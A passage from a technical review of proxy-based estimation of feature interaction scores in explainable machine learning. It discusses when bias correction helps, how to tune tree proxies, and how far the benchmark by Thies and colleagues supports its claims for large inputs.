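Correction replaces the proxy's bias with sampling noise, which grows quickly with the size of the feature groups. It reliably reduced the error for single features, but its effect for larger groups depended on the number of features and model calls.

Thies and colleagues measured the effect on 32 of the tabular datasets. For pairs, correction still helped with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it increased the error in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. They recommend correction mainly below 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than d^(k − 1), where d is the number of features and k is the group size. In their experiments with medium-sized games, the budget had to exceed 10,000 calls.

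With 35,000 calls, correction improved pair scores for Banzhaf interactions only up to about 35 features, whereas for SII it still helped at 90 features.

For long texts and wide tables, users therefore usually have to accept the uncorrected scores. They can check the proxy's fit on new coalitions, but a good fit does not guarantee that every score is right, because a weak interaction has little effect on the fit.

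### Missing pairs and tuning

Without correction, two features that never share a path in any tree get a pair score of exactly 0. This makes the explanation short and fast to compute, but a zero may mean either that the features do not interact or that the trees did not capture the interaction. A tree of depth 3 can put at most 10 pairs of features on a shared path, so 2,000 such trees can give non-zero scores to at most 20,000 of the 1.6 million pairs in the largest dataset. Correction usually gives every pair a non-zero score, but with so many features, most of that score may be noise.

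The number and depth of the trees also affect accuracy. XGBoost's default is 100 trees of depth 6. When Thies and colleagues searched for better settings, about 2,000 shallow trees often worked best for games with many features. A fixed setting of 2,000 trees of depth 3 was more accurate than the default at small budgets, and at all tested budgets for the datasets with more than 1,000 features. For medium-sized games, the default caught up as the budget grew, and deeper trees became more useful.

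Tuning needs no additional model calls, but it takes computing time. The full search tried 200 settings with five-fold cross-validation, so it trained about 1,000 proxies. Such a search is worthwhile only if model calls are slow or expensive.

Trees were not always the best proxy. Thies and colleagues also tested a linear formula with one coefficient for each group of features up to the chosen size. It was more accurate than the trees for Banzhaf pair scores on a crime dataset with 101 features and a soybean dataset with 35. For SII pairs on three datasets with 33 to 36 features, KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate method when the budget was large. But for triples or long inputs, these regressions soon have too many coefficients to fit.

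### Tree proxies for tree models

The benchmark may favor tree proxies because 24 of its 54 explained models are themselves boosted trees. It includes them partly because exact scores for more than 25 features are rarely available, except for models with a known structure such as trees.

Thies and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that ProxySHAP keeps its advantage on TabPFN, image and text networks, graph networks, CLIP and artificial sums of AND games. The reply is convincing for small inputs, where the benchmark includes many neural networks with exact scores. KernelSHAP-IQ and the linear formula also won on several datasets where the explained model was a boosted tree, so using the same kind of model as a proxy does not guarantee the best result.

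The evidence is weaker for large inputs. Among the 54 datasets, the only models with more than 35 features are boosted trees, including all three with more than 1,000. The artificial games have 70 and 90 features, and the CLIP test has no true scores. ProxySPEX adds some evidence, because its trees predicted the outputs of language models well for inputs of up to 512 words. But that test measured the overall fit, not the accuracy of individual interaction scores.

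### Better estimates of the same value function

A more accurate proxy brings the interaction scores closer to those of the game v, however v is defined. *TN-SHAP-G* treats the baseline and the masking method as modeling choices that define the game. Under conditional removal, even a perfect proxy can therefore give a non-zero interaction for correlated features whose effects the model only adds together.

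The choice also affects the benchmark's true scores. For tables with more than 25 features, Thies and colleagues used marginal removal with 50 background rows, half the minimum that SHAP's documentation recommends. The errors they report measure the distance to the exact scores for those 50 rows, and those scores could change with a different or larger background.
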